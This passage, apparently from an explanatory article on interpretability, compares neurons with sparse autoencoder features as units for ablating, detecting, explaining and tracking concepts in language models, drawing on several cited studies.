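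Features can also miss some of the inputs they seem to represent. One feature for tokens beginning with "s" failed to activate on 682 such tokens, and 306 of these activated a feature for "st" instead. Removing only the "s" feature would leave those cases largely unaffected.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for hierarchies without using labels. For each feature, they found the smallest other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When the covering feature was itself fairly specific, it represented a broader category 70% of the time. For example, a feature for news media covered features for Reuters and CNN. However, 87% of features were covered only by a very broad one. Features form families, but these often differ from the ones a person would draw up.

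### Choosing a unit for a purpose

A researcher could weaken "bee" by the same amount using either neurons or features, then compare the damage to "wasp", "daisy" and unrelated classes. Training an autoencoder would be worthwhile if features did clearly less damage, but neurons would be the simpler choice if the damage were equal. Li and Subramani found nearly equal specificity, which gives no reason to prefer features for whole tasks, but closely related concepts would be a harder test.

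To detect a concept, a unit only has to respond reliably to new examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a fitted direction seems the better choice when good labels exist, while neurons are useful when there are none. Neurons also steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

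The better unit for explaining a computation is the one that reproduces the model's behaviour with fewer units and links, and whose descriptions let researchers predict the effects of interventions. Researchers would need to write down those predictions before intervening, and count an autoencoder's error term as unexplained. Arora and colleagues' results on verb agreement slightly favour neurons, because circuits of neurons are about as small as circuits of autoencoder features and leave no reconstruction error.

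Neurons are also convenient for following a concept through training, because researchers don't have to train a second model for each saved version. But the groups Wilam followed in OpenCoder kept changing. Features learned from one version would be better for this purpose, despite the extra training, if they still identified the same concept in later versions after the neuron group had changed.
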